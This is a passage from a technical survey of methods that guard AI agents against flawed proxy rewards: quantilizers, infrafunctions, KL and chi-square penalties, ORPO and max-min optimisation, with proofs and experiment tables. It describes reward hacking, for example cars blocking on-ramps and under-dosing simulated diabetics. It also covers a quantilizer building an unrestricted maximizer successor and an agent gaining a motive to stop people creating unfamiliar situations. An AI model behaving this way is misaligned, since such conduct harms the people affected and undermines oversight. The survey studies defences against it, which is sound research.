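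*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a program that uses regret to decide what to ask a user about rewards. The program starts with an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. It finds the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest, along with the reward function and rival policy that produce that regret. It then picks a reward whose range is still wide and that one of the two policies would often collect, and asks the user whether that reward is above the midpoint of its range.

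In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the ranges, because most of it did not affect which policy was best. Except at the start, the program even achieved better worst-case scores than versions that used maximin to choose policies and questions. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, its questions covered 12% of the 900 rewards, compared with 68% for a maximin version.

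These results assume that the true reward lies within the initial limits and that the user answers correctly. Exact calculation was feasible only for small problems, though a faster approximation worked well. The experimenters had the program ask a question at every step, so the results show that regret is a good guide to which question to ask. They don't show that an agent would choose to ask when asking has a downside.

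### Caution that fades as a model succeeds

An agent could also adjust its caution to how well it has understood things so far. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that has several models of how its actions lead to outcomes and suspects that all of them are wrong. It updates their probabilities $m(q)$ by Bayes' rule, but values an action at

$$\sum_q m(q)\, \min_p \Big( \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} D(p \,\|\, q) \Big)$$

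Here $u$ is the agent's utility and $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the relative entropy, measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from the model $q$. An imaginary adversary may replace each model with a less favourable distribution, but incurs a penalty for moving far from it. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the penalty is so large that the agent averages over its models. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent approaches maximin over everything its models don't rule out.

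The agent sets $\lambda$ from experience. It compares the likelihood of the data under its best model with the likelihood under the best of a much wider range of distributions. It then divides the logarithm of the ratio of these likelihoods by the number of observations and by a constant $c$. The result shrinks to zero and the agent's caution fades if one of its models is right, but some caution remains if all of them are wrong.

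Lanzani gives the example of an agent that can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance. A Bayesian agent settles on the 40% model, which fits the data better, and bets on tails forever, losing an average of 0.2 per round. Under Lanzani's rule, the average gap approaches $0.2 \ln 1.5$, or about 0.08, so $\lambda$ approaches $0.2 \ln 1.5 / c$. The agent prefers staying out to betting on tails once $\lambda$ exceeds $\ln 1.5$, so it ends up staying out if $c$ is below 0.2.

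Lanzani proves that a suitable $c$ makes the agent both safe and effective if one model fits best whatever the agent does and a technical condition holds. The agent's long-run average payoff is then close to what it could have guaranteed, even if every model is wrong, and close to the best possible if a model is nearly right. In some problems, no rule that makes caution fade much faster or much slower is both safe and effective. An agent with too little caution acts like a Bayesian who trusts the closest model if its behaviour settles down, while one with too much caution ends up following maximin.

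However, the agent's behaviour may not settle down. In Lanzani's model of a central bank, the bank's models explain the effects of a conservative policy well, so its caution fades and it tries an aggressive policy. The models explain the effects of that policy poorly, so its caution returns and it goes back to the conservative policy.

Lanzani's agent knows its utility function and doubts only its models of outcomes, but designers could apply the same idea to models of what people want. The agent's caution would then depend on how well those models predict people's reactions. But R1 and R2 may predict much the same reactions to everything the agent has done so far. If it has only ever used the slow method, people will have been satisfied, as both predict, and its caution will fade. It may then try the quick method, like the central bank turning to an aggressive policy. If R2 is right, people's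 complaints will restore its caution, but only after damage that may be permanent.

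## Worst-case choice over reward functions and quantilization

The behavior of a maximin agent with a short list of candidate reward functions depends heavily on which candidates its designers chose, since one far-fetched candidate can make it do nothing. Designers could instead have the agent consider every reward function within a certain distance of the proxy. Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* shows that if distance means average error on typical actions, the best policy is to pick at random among the typical actions that score well on the proxy. Alignment researchers had already proposed this method, called quantilization, for other reasons.

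### Swapping beliefs and rewards

An infradistribution is a set of beliefs, and it gives each reward function the lowest expected value under any of them. An infrafunction swaps the roles. It is a set $S$ of reward functions, and it gives each probability distribution $\mu$ over actions the lowest expected reward under any of them:

$$U(\mu) = \min_{V \in S} \sum_x \mu(x)\, V(x)$$

The swap works because probabilities and rewards enter the sum in the same way. An "action" $x$ can also be a complete plan.

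An agent with a single reward function never strictly prefers a random choice. If one action earns 5 and another earns 3, tossing a coin between them earns 4 on average, and no mixture earns more than 5. The agent may randomise between actions that tie for best, but always taking one of them would do just as well. Appel points out that this seems to undermine every safety proposal that relies on random behaviour. An agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove the randomness, because it would score higher without it.

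An agent that maximises its worst-case reward over several reward functions can do strictly better by randomising. For example, the bird that couldn't tell which of two levers dropped good seeds did best by dividing its time between them. Each lever fails under a different reward function, so using both earns the bird some reward under either one.

Appel also proves a converse. A rule for scoring distributions is concave if a mixture of two distributions never scores less than the same weighted average of their scores. Under a mild continuity condition, every concave rule gives the worst-case expected reward over some set of reward functions. So whenever a concave rule favours randomising, some set of possible errors in the reward would make randomising the cautious choice.

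### The cost of relying on a few actions

Let $f$ be the proxy reward and $V$ the true reward. Let $\nu$ be a reference distribution, which describes how often a trusted person or system would take each action. Suppose the designers know only that the average error under this distribution is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,|f(x) - V(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

The agent prepares for every $V$ that satisfies this condition. Let $M$ be the largest value of $\mu(x)/\nu(x)$, that is, the most by which the agent's policy multiplies the reference probability of any action. The policy's guaranteed true reward is then

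$$\mu(f) - \varepsilon M$$

where $\mu(f)$ is its expected proxy reward.

To prove this, write $D = f - V$ for the amount by which the proxy overestimates each action. The policy's true reward is $\mu(f)$ minus the average of $D$ under $\mu$, and

$$\sum_x \mu(x) D(x) = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\,\nu(x) D(x) \le M \sum_x \nu(x)|D(x)| \le M\varepsilon$$

So the policy never loses more than $M\varepsilon$. It can lose exactly that much if all the error falls on the action $x^*$ with the highest ratio, because the proxy can then overestimate $x^*$ by $\varepsilon/\nu(x^*)$ and the agent takes it with probability $M\nu(x^*)$. If the agent sometimes takes an action with zero reference probability, the possible loss is unlimited.

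For a given $M$, the agent can give each action $x$ a probability of at most $M\nu(x)$. To get the most proxy reward, it should give the highest-scoring action the full amount allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The last action chosen may get less than its full amount. This policy is a quantilizer, which samples from the top $1/M$ of the reference distribution's probability mass, with actions ranked by the proxy.

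A smaller fraction raises the average proxy reward but also the possible loss. The best compromise is to keep adding actions as long as the next one's proxy score exceeds the reward guaranteed so far.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, with proxy scores spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1, and an average error of 0.01. The errors add up to 10, and a single action may account for all of it. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can therefore lose 10. A top-1% quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring actions, so it takes the faulty one at most a tenth of the time and loses at most 1 on average.

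| Actions the agent picks from | Average proxy reward | Largest average loss | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 1.00 | 10.00 | −9.00 |
| Top 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 141 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

No policy can guarantee more than the top-141 quantilizer's 0.859. Lowering every proxy score above 0.859 to 0.859 changes the top 141 scores by a total of 10, so the result is one of the reward functions that the agent must prepare for. No policy can earn more than 0.859 under that reward function.

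Under this lowered reward function, the top 141 actions are equally good. An agent that adopted this function as its only goal would therefore have no reason to randomise, and could lose 10 again if it settled on one action. The agent needs the whole set of reward functions to keep its protection. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) similarly shows that the best policy for a set of reward functions is also a best policy for some mixture of them, though it may not be the only one.

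### Errors of other shapes

Appel's full theorem measures the error with an exponent $p$ between 1 and infinity. If

$$\Big(\sum_x \nu(x)\,|f(x)-V(x)|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

then the policy's guaranteed true reward is

$$\mu(f) - \varepsilon \left\| \frac{d\mu}{d\nu} \right\|_q, \qquad \left\| \frac{d\mu}{d\nu} \right\|_q = \Big(\sum_x \nu(x) \Big(\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\Big)^{q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

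where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The set of reward functions that meet the condition is called an Lp ball around $f$. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\nu(x)\max(f(x)-b,\,0)^{p-1}$, for some threshold $b$.

With $p = 1$, $q$ is infinite, the penalty is the largest ratio $M$, and the best policy is a quantilizer. With $p = 2$, errors count by their squares, so large errors use up more of the allowance. In the example, the proxy could overestimate a single action by at most about 0.32, compared with 10 with $p = 1$, so the agent can optimise harder. Among equally common actions, one that is three times as far above the threshold gets three times the probability. The penalty is closely related to the chi-square penalty, another measure of how far a policy departs from a reference.

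With $p = \infty$, the proxy is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on every action that the reference distribution includes. Concentrating on a few of these actions then doesn't increase the worst-case error, so the agent can take the highest-scoring one. How hard an agent should optimise therefore depends on how the errors are spread as well as on how large they are.

In *Infrafunctions Proofs*, Appel derives the guarantee for every $p$ from Hölder's inequality, which generalises the argument above. Appel derives the formula for the best policy only at a "physics level of rigor", by showing that moving a little probability between actions brings no gain.

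### Quantilizers before infrafunctions

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer. A maximizer might reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. If this action has very low probability under the reference distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to take it, even if it scores highly on the proxy.

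Taylor proved that if actions have a hidden cost, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the reference distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with the same limit on cost. Appel credits Taylor and Kosoy with working out the connection to worst-case choice, and adds the version for other values of $p$ and an argument about self-modification.

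Taylor's result concerns hidden costs, which are never negative. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey considers other forms of error. If no action is much worse than it looks, maximizing may be best. In the example with 1,000 actions, if the proxy overestimated no action by more than 0.05, the maximizer would be guaranteed at least 0.95, more than any quantilizer.

The problem is harder when actions can be much better or much worse than they look and the designers know only that the errors roughly cancel out. Suppose the proxy overestimates one common action by a million and underestimates another, equally common action by a million. The net error under the reference distribution is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps the first action and drops the second does terribly. Only imitating the reference distribution is safe in this case. The condition on average error rules this case out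 because it counts underestimates as well as overestimates. To rely on that condition, designers have to know that typical behaviour contains neither much hidden harm nor much hidden good.

Carey thinks that a fully general, autonomous AI would face two-sided errors like these, because its actions could have enormous effects in either direction. Quantilizing might suit narrower tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. Quantilizing also needs people to have put everything important into either the proxy or their own behaviour. This is more plausible than a perfect proxy, since someone who forgets to penalise a mistake may still avoid making it.

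### Experiments and approximations

A small experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows both the benefit and the remaining risk of quantilization. Agents moved around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. Another tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, spent almost all of a million steps on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent observed about as much reward but received much more true reward.

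The quantilizing agent's results also varied much more. An agent that picks a high-scoring tile at random and stays there picks the faulty tile one time in five with four goal tiles, and half the time with only one. The best cut-off depended on the number of goal tiles, which designers might not know.

The answers a language model gives before any reinforcement learning could serve as a practical reference distribution. In the discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, a reader proposes drawing $n$ answers from such a model and keeping the best. An answer $x$ can be chosen only if at least one of the $n$ draws produces it, which happens with probability at most $n\nu(x)$. Best-of-$n$ sampling therefore has the same limit on its losses, $n\varepsilon$, as a quantilizer that uses the top $1/n$. In the example above, the best of 100 draws has an average proxy score of about 0.99, almost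 as high as the top-1% quantilizer's.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, as a broad class of sampling methods optimise harder, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The researchers call the peak in the rise-then-fall pattern the hacking threshold, and try to set the strength of optimisation close to it. Finding this peak requires evidence about the true reward. A quantilizer can choose its fraction without such evidence, but only if someone supplies $\varepsilon$.

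### Other penalties as worst cases

To give the same protection, a penalty on unusual actions has to depend on the agent's whole distribution over actions. Carey warns that subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unusual action doesn't work, because the result is still an ordinary reward function, so the agent can settle on a single action with a large hidden loss.

Developers of language models often use a penalty of this kind, the KL divergence. The agent maximises

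$$\mu(f) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\beta f(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference distribution is uniform, this is the softmax rule. Appel wrote of not knowing which uncertainty about the reward would lead an agent to use it. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, had already found an answer. The agent behaves as if an adversary could lower the reward of each action by $D(x)$, where a negative $D(x)$ means an increase, subject to

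$$\sum_x \nu(x)\, e^{\beta D(x)} \le 1$$

The adversary can lower a reward only by raising others. With 1,000 equally likely actions and $\beta = 1$, it can lower one action's reward by 5 if it raises all the others by about 0.16. But it can never lower one by more than 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. For an action with a reference probability of one in a million, the limit is 13.8. By contrast, an average error of 0.01 would allow the proxy to overestimate the same action by 10,000.

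The KL penalty therefore gives much weaker protection against large errors on rare actions. Suppose this one-in-a-million action has a proxy score of 30 and no other action scores above 1. An agent with the KL penalty and $\beta = 1$ takes it almost every time, because $e^{30}$ is about ten trillion. A top-1% quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000.

Brekelmans and colleagues also trained agents in a grid where picking up a pill gave a reward of 5 and stepping in water gave a reward of −1. Next to the pill, the imagined adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent was indifferent between its options. A stronger penalty protected against larger changes to the reward but reduced the reward that the agent could guarantee.

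Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a related method that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that it also maximises the worst case over a set of reward functions that depends on the policy. They trained agents to push a puck to a goal, then added a barrier. The ordinary agent always used one route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy agent used many routes and often got around it. The test changed the environment but not the reward, so it supports their separate result about changed environments more than their result about wrong rewards.

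Eysenbach and Levine say that the method is not robust for the reward function used in training. Brekelmans and colleagues explain why. The entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference only by a constant, so both lead to the same policy. But the constant changes the set of reward functions that the guarantee covers. With the bonus, the adversary's worst choice never lowers any reward, so the guarantee covers only rewards at least as high as the original. With the KL penalty, it also covers some lower rewards.

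The same agent can therefore have two different guarantees, depending on how someone writes its objective. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) contains a general theorem of this type, which covers any concave objective under a continuity condition. Almost any penalty protects against some errors in the reward, so a worst-case interpretation is little reason to favour a penalty unless the set it protects against includes the errors found in real proxies. The set for quantilizers at least has a simple meaning, which designers can compare with what they know about their proxy.

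Geometric averaging also fits the framework. Suppose the bird gives weight 0.9 to the reward function that values only Lever 1's seeds and 0.1 to the one that values only Lever 2's. If it spends a fraction $s$ of its time on Lever 1, the weighted geometric average of its two scores is $s^{0.9}(1-s)^{0.1}$, which is highest when $s = 0.9$. The bird would spend all its time on Lever 1 under ordinary averaging, and would split its time equally under maximin, whatever the weights.

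Appel proves that the geometric average is an infrafunction but leaves open which reward functions it takes the worst case over. For a finite list of rewards, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives one answer. If $J_i$ is the policy's score under reward function $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, then

$$\prod_i J_i^{w_i} = \inf\Big\{\sum_i w_i c_i J_i \;:\; c_i > 0,\; \prod_i c_i^{w_i} = 1\Big\}$$

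The agent behaves as if it averaged the scores without knowing how to convert them to a common scale, and assumed the least favourable conversion. Multiplying all scores under one reward function by a constant therefore never changes its choice, which avoids one of the problems with ordinary averaging and minimax regret. Its choice still depends on where each reward function's zero is set, and no score may be negative. One reader of Appel's post prefers to see the geometric average as a way to compromise, since it generalises John Nash's solution for how two bargainers should divide a gain.

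### Keeping the same goal

An agent with an infrafunction has no reason to remove its randomness at the start, because the random policy scores highest by its own standard. Appel also wants the agent to have no reason to change its goal later, after it learns more about its situation.

As with infradistributions, the agent needs to remember branches that didn't happen. Suppose the bird's keeper wants either seeds or fruit, and the bird doesn't know which. A coin toss sends the bird to an orchard or a seed shed. In the orchard it can only collect fruit, which is worth 1 if the keeper wants fruit and 0 otherwise. In the shed it can collect seeds, which are worth 1 if the keeper wants seeds and 0 otherwise, or prepare a snack worth 0.4 either way.

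| Plan for the shed | Average if seeds count | Average if fruit counts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect seeds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prepare the snack | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before the toss, collecting seeds is the better plan. But a bird that reaches the shed and forgets about the orchard will compare a worst case of 0 for seeds with 0.4 for the snack and abandon the plan.

Appel's update prevents this. After the agent observes a history $h$, each reward function $V$ in the set becomes

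$$P(h)\,V + \mathbb{E}[V \text{ in the other branches}]$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of the history, and the second term is the part of the plan's expected reward that comes from the branches that didn't happen. In the shed, the reward function for fruit gets an extra 0.5 from the orchard, and the one for seeds gets nothing. Collecting seeds is then worth 0.5 in the worst case and the snack 0.2, so the bird keeps to its plan.

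Appel proves that, in a known environment, an agent that updates this way does at least as well by its original standard as it would if it switched to any other infrafunction. This answers the objection that a smarter agent would always rewrite its goal to stop randomising.

One drawback of consistency is that a bird in the shed that collects seeds provides nothing of value if the keeper wants fruit. The update also never removes a reward function from the set, so the agent doesn't narrow down what the keeper wants. Appel describes such an agent as one that thinks its reward is "unfixably corrupted".

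### What the error bound has to exclude

In the discussion of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, one reader objects that keeping the same goal is not enough, because a quantilizer could leave its own code alone and build another AI system that maximises the proxy without any protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

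MIRI's partial answer was that a quantilizer doesn't simply look for high proxy scores, so it will rarely build a maximizer if the reference distribution rarely does, even though building one may be an excellent way to get a high score. However, if one in 1,000 reference actions launches an unrestricted maximizer, and this action has the highest proxy score, a top-1% quantilizer will launch one 10% of the time.

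The theorem remains valid in this case, but its premise may be false. If the reference distribution launches a maximizer once in 1,000 times and the maximizer causes a loss of a million, this action alone adds 1,000 to the average error. Designers who had assumed an error of 0.01 would be relying on a guarantee that doesn't apply. With the correct figure, the best policy might be to imitate the reference distribution, which would still launch a maximizer just as often.

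The same reader concludes that the safety guarantee comes mostly from the bound $\varepsilon$. If the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer is safe too, since plans that build a dangerous optimizer must be very rare in the reference distribution. If it fails, the infrafunction doesn't help. The reader expects it to fail for simple reference distributions, because they don't distinguish plans that create optimizers from other plans. Most of the highest-scoring plans may then be ones that create optimizers. This seems the most serious objection to the approach, because the theorem gives no way to determine $\varepsilon$.

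The average error would be difficult to measure. An action with a reference probability of one in a million and a hidden loss of 10,000 adds 0.01 to it, the entire amount the example allows. To be 95% confident that the probability of such an action is no higher than one in a million, designers would need to observe about three million trials without a disaster. But running the reference policy that many times means accepting any rare disasters it causes.

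Another reader suggests using human behaviour in a limited setting as the reference distribution. This would exclude some dangerous actions because people can't rewrite themselves as AI systems, although they can build AI systems. Designers would need an accurate model of that behaviour. A narrow reference distribution is easier to trust, but it prevents the agent from finding useful actions that people wouldn't take.

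MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose an agent trades on a stock market for ten days and samples each day's action from the top 10% of human actions. A particular sequence of ten actions can then be $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be for a human. If the errors of separate days add up, the expected loss is still at most 10 times the human one. But if the harm comes from a combination of trades, such as gradually cornering a market, the expected loss may be up to ten billion times the human one. The agent could instead sample a whole ten-day plan from the top 10% of human plans. This would restore the limit of 10 times the human loss, but would usually improve less on human trading.

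As a remedy, the first reader suggests drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and plans, and making the agent assume much lower rewards outside them. An infrafunction can represent these boundaries by including reward functions that fall sharply beyond them. If the infrafunction applies to everything that happens, not only to the agent's own plans, it can also discourage the agent from building a dangerous successor. The agent would then also have a reason to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar situations, a side effect the reader thinks is unavoidable.

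## Training against every reward that correlates with the proxy

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on a bound on the proxy's average error, which designers can't easily find. They may be more willing to say that the proxy correlates with the true reward, as higher speeds do with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. Two groups have based training methods for neural networks on this kind of assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng train the agent for the worst-case reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

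### Correlation under a reference policy

How well two rewards correlate depends on which states the agent visits and which actions it takes there. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The reference policy has occupancy measure $\nu$, and a new policy has occupancy measure $\mu$. The new policy's average reward is $\mu(R) = \sum \mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$, summed over all state-action pairs $(s,a)$.

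Now shift and rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call the standardised proxy $f$ and the standardised true reward $V$. The proxy is $r$-correlated with the true reward if

$$\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, f(s,a)\, V(s,a) = r$$

for some $r$ above 0. If $r = 1$, the two agree wherever the reference policy goes. If $r$ is close to 0, the proxy says almost nothing about the true reward. Reward hacking, in the sense of earning less true reward than the reference policy, then means $\mu(V) < 0$.

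This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. The two rewards may differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely or never goes, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that proxies in realistic simulators do fail there. In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars that maximise average speed stop on the on-ramp, so the highway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so this failure barely affects the correlation. Learned rewards can meet the definition too, since a reward model trained on answers from the reference policy will correlate with the true reward if it predicts well on new answers from that policy.

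### Penalising where the agent goes

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy is $r$-correlated, then

$$\mu(V) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mu(f) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\chi\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\Big(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)} - 1\Big)^2$$

provided that the new policy never goes where the reference policy doesn't. The quantity $\chi^2$, the chi-square divergence, is 0 if the two policies spend their time in the same way, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours something that the reference policy rarely does. The bound suggests a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximises

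$$\mu(\tilde R) - \lambda\,\chi, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy $\tilde R$ under the reference policy. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty.

The KL penalty common for language models applies to the agent's actions instead, so it can stay small during reward hacking in tasks with many steps. In one test environment, the agent treats a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy counts the cost of treatment but not the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step has almost the same distribution of actions as the reference policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy measure includes the glucose levels, so a penalty on it increases with the drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can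 give a general lower bound on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its actions don't affect which state comes next.

ORPO needs the ratio $\mu/\nu$, which nobody can calculate exactly in a large environment. It therefore trains a second network, a discriminator, to classify which of the two policies produced a given state and action. A well-trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio.

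The other environments are a pandemic simulator in which the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing under a sprinkler, and a language model. For the language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
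|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent hacked its proxy. ORPO beat the reference policy in every environment, and in the traffic and glucose ones it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. But the experimenters used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which designers with only a proxy could not do.

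### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng ask for the lowest true reward that a policy could earn if all they know is that the proxy is $r$-correlated. To find it, split the standardised true reward into two parts:

$$V = r f + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; Z$$

The first part of the reward is a multiple of the proxy, and the correlation fixes its size. The second part, $Z$, can be any function with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 that is uncorrelated with $f$ under the reference policy. An imagined adversary chooses $Z$ to lower the agent's reward.

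Let $g = \mu(f)$ be the policy's gain on the proxy. The rest is geometry. Treat $\mu/\nu - 1$, the change from the reference policy, as an arrow of length $\chi$. Its component in the direction of $f$ is $g$, so by Pythagoras the remainder has length $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$. Since $Z$ is perpendicular to $f$, it can act only on this remainder, and it does the most damage by pointing the opposite way. The worst case is therefore

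$$r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

and the method, max-min policy optimization, trains the agent to maximise it. The first term is the share of the proxy gain that must carry over to the true reward. The second is a charge for changes in behaviour that the proxy gain doesn't explain. Subtracting $g^2$ means that an agent pays nothing for the changes it had to make to raise the proxy.

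Suppose the reference policy picks evenly among 100 actions, and the standardised proxy gives 50 of them a score of 1 and the other 50 a score of −1. Let $r = 0.8$. An agent that picks evenly among the 50 high-scoring actions has $g = 1$ and $\chi = 1$, so its true reward is certain to be 0.8 standard deviations above the reference policy's. An agent that always picks one high-scoring action also has $g = 1$, but its $\chi^2$ is 99, and its true reward could be 5.1 standard deviations below the reference policy's. To be sure of an improvement, the agent must spread its choices over at least 27 of the 50. If $r$ were only 0.4, it would need at least 46, which leaves little room to optimise.

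Liu, Sun and Zheng state the guarantee as a theorem. If the true reward has the assumed correlation, the policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least the worst case above, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Like ORPO's bound, the theorem requires that the agent go only where the reference policy goes. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low.

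Liu, Sun and Zheng call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak compared with theirs. Their guarantee is tighter because it is the exact worst case, and ORPO's bound usually lies below it. For the agent that spreads over all 50 actions, ORPO's bound is 0.5, while the exact worst case is 0.8. But algebra shows that both bounds are above zero under the same condition, $g > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\chi$, so both methods guarantee that the same policies beat the reference policy. They rank policies differently, however, and so train the agent to do different things.

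### Chi-square penalties as infrafunctions

Liu, Sun and Zheng work outside infra-Bayesianism and cite none of its literature, yet their objective belongs to the same family as Appel's. In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, the guaranteed reward when squared errors are limited (the case $p = 2$) is $\mu(f) - \varepsilon\,\|d\mu/d\nu\|_2$. The norm is a chi-square penalty in disguise:

$$\Big\|\frac{d\mu}{d\nu}\Big\|_2^2 = \sum \nu\Big(\frac{\mu}{\nu}\Big)^2 = 1 + \chi^2$$

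The extra 1 is there because Appel's agent also allows for the proxy being too high on average under the reference distribution. Ruling that out changes the penalty, and ruling out errors that correlate with the proxy changes it again:

| Errors the agent prepares for | Worst case | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any error of typical size $\varepsilon$ | $\mu(f) - \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ | Appel's infrafunction |
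| Errors that average zero | $\mu(f) - \varepsilon\,\chi$ | ORPO, with $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-r^2}$ |
| Errors that average zero and don't correlate with $f$ | $\mu(f) - \varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ | Max-min, with $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ |

The second row also gives a short proof of ORPO's bound. Shrinking the true reward $V$ to $rV$ puts it at a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ from $f$, so it is one of the rewards that the agent prepares for. Dividing the worst case by $r$ then gives the bound on $V$. The third row is the max-min objective divided by $r$, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

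An infrafunction requires a convex set of rewards. The rewards with a correlation of exactly $r$ don't form one, but adding their mixtures leaves the worst case unchanged. Appel's proof that an agent maximizing an infrafunction can update without wanting a different goal should therefore cover both methods in a known environment, though neither group considers agents that update. Appel's formula for the best policy applies less well, because it assumes that the agent can choose any distribution, whereas an agent that moves between states can produce only the occupancy measures that its environment permits. A language model answering single prompts doesn't have this restriction.

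### Results in the five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method in the same five environments. They first noticed that the loss of ORPO's discriminator stayed at about 1.4 in the traffic simulator, which is what a discriminator would get by always guessing fifty-fifty. They trained the discriminator much longer, for their own method and for a second version of ORPO, and the loss fell below 0.2. This raised the training time from 5 to 10 hours in the traffic simulator and from 7 to 37 hours in the glucose environment.

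The table below gives the true returns. The reference policies' scores differ from those in the earlier table, so only comparisons within a table are meaningful.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer-trained discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
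| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

The last column shows a variant for rewards with known features. On the true reward, max-min did better than the original ORPO in two environments and worse in three. Max-min beat the reference policy in all five, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic simulator, which counts as reward hacking. With the language model, the average of five small reward models scored 16.12, lower than either method.

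Max-min is meant to do well on the worst case, and there the differences were much larger. These returns are standardised so that the reference policy scores 0:

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, longer-trained discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
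| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

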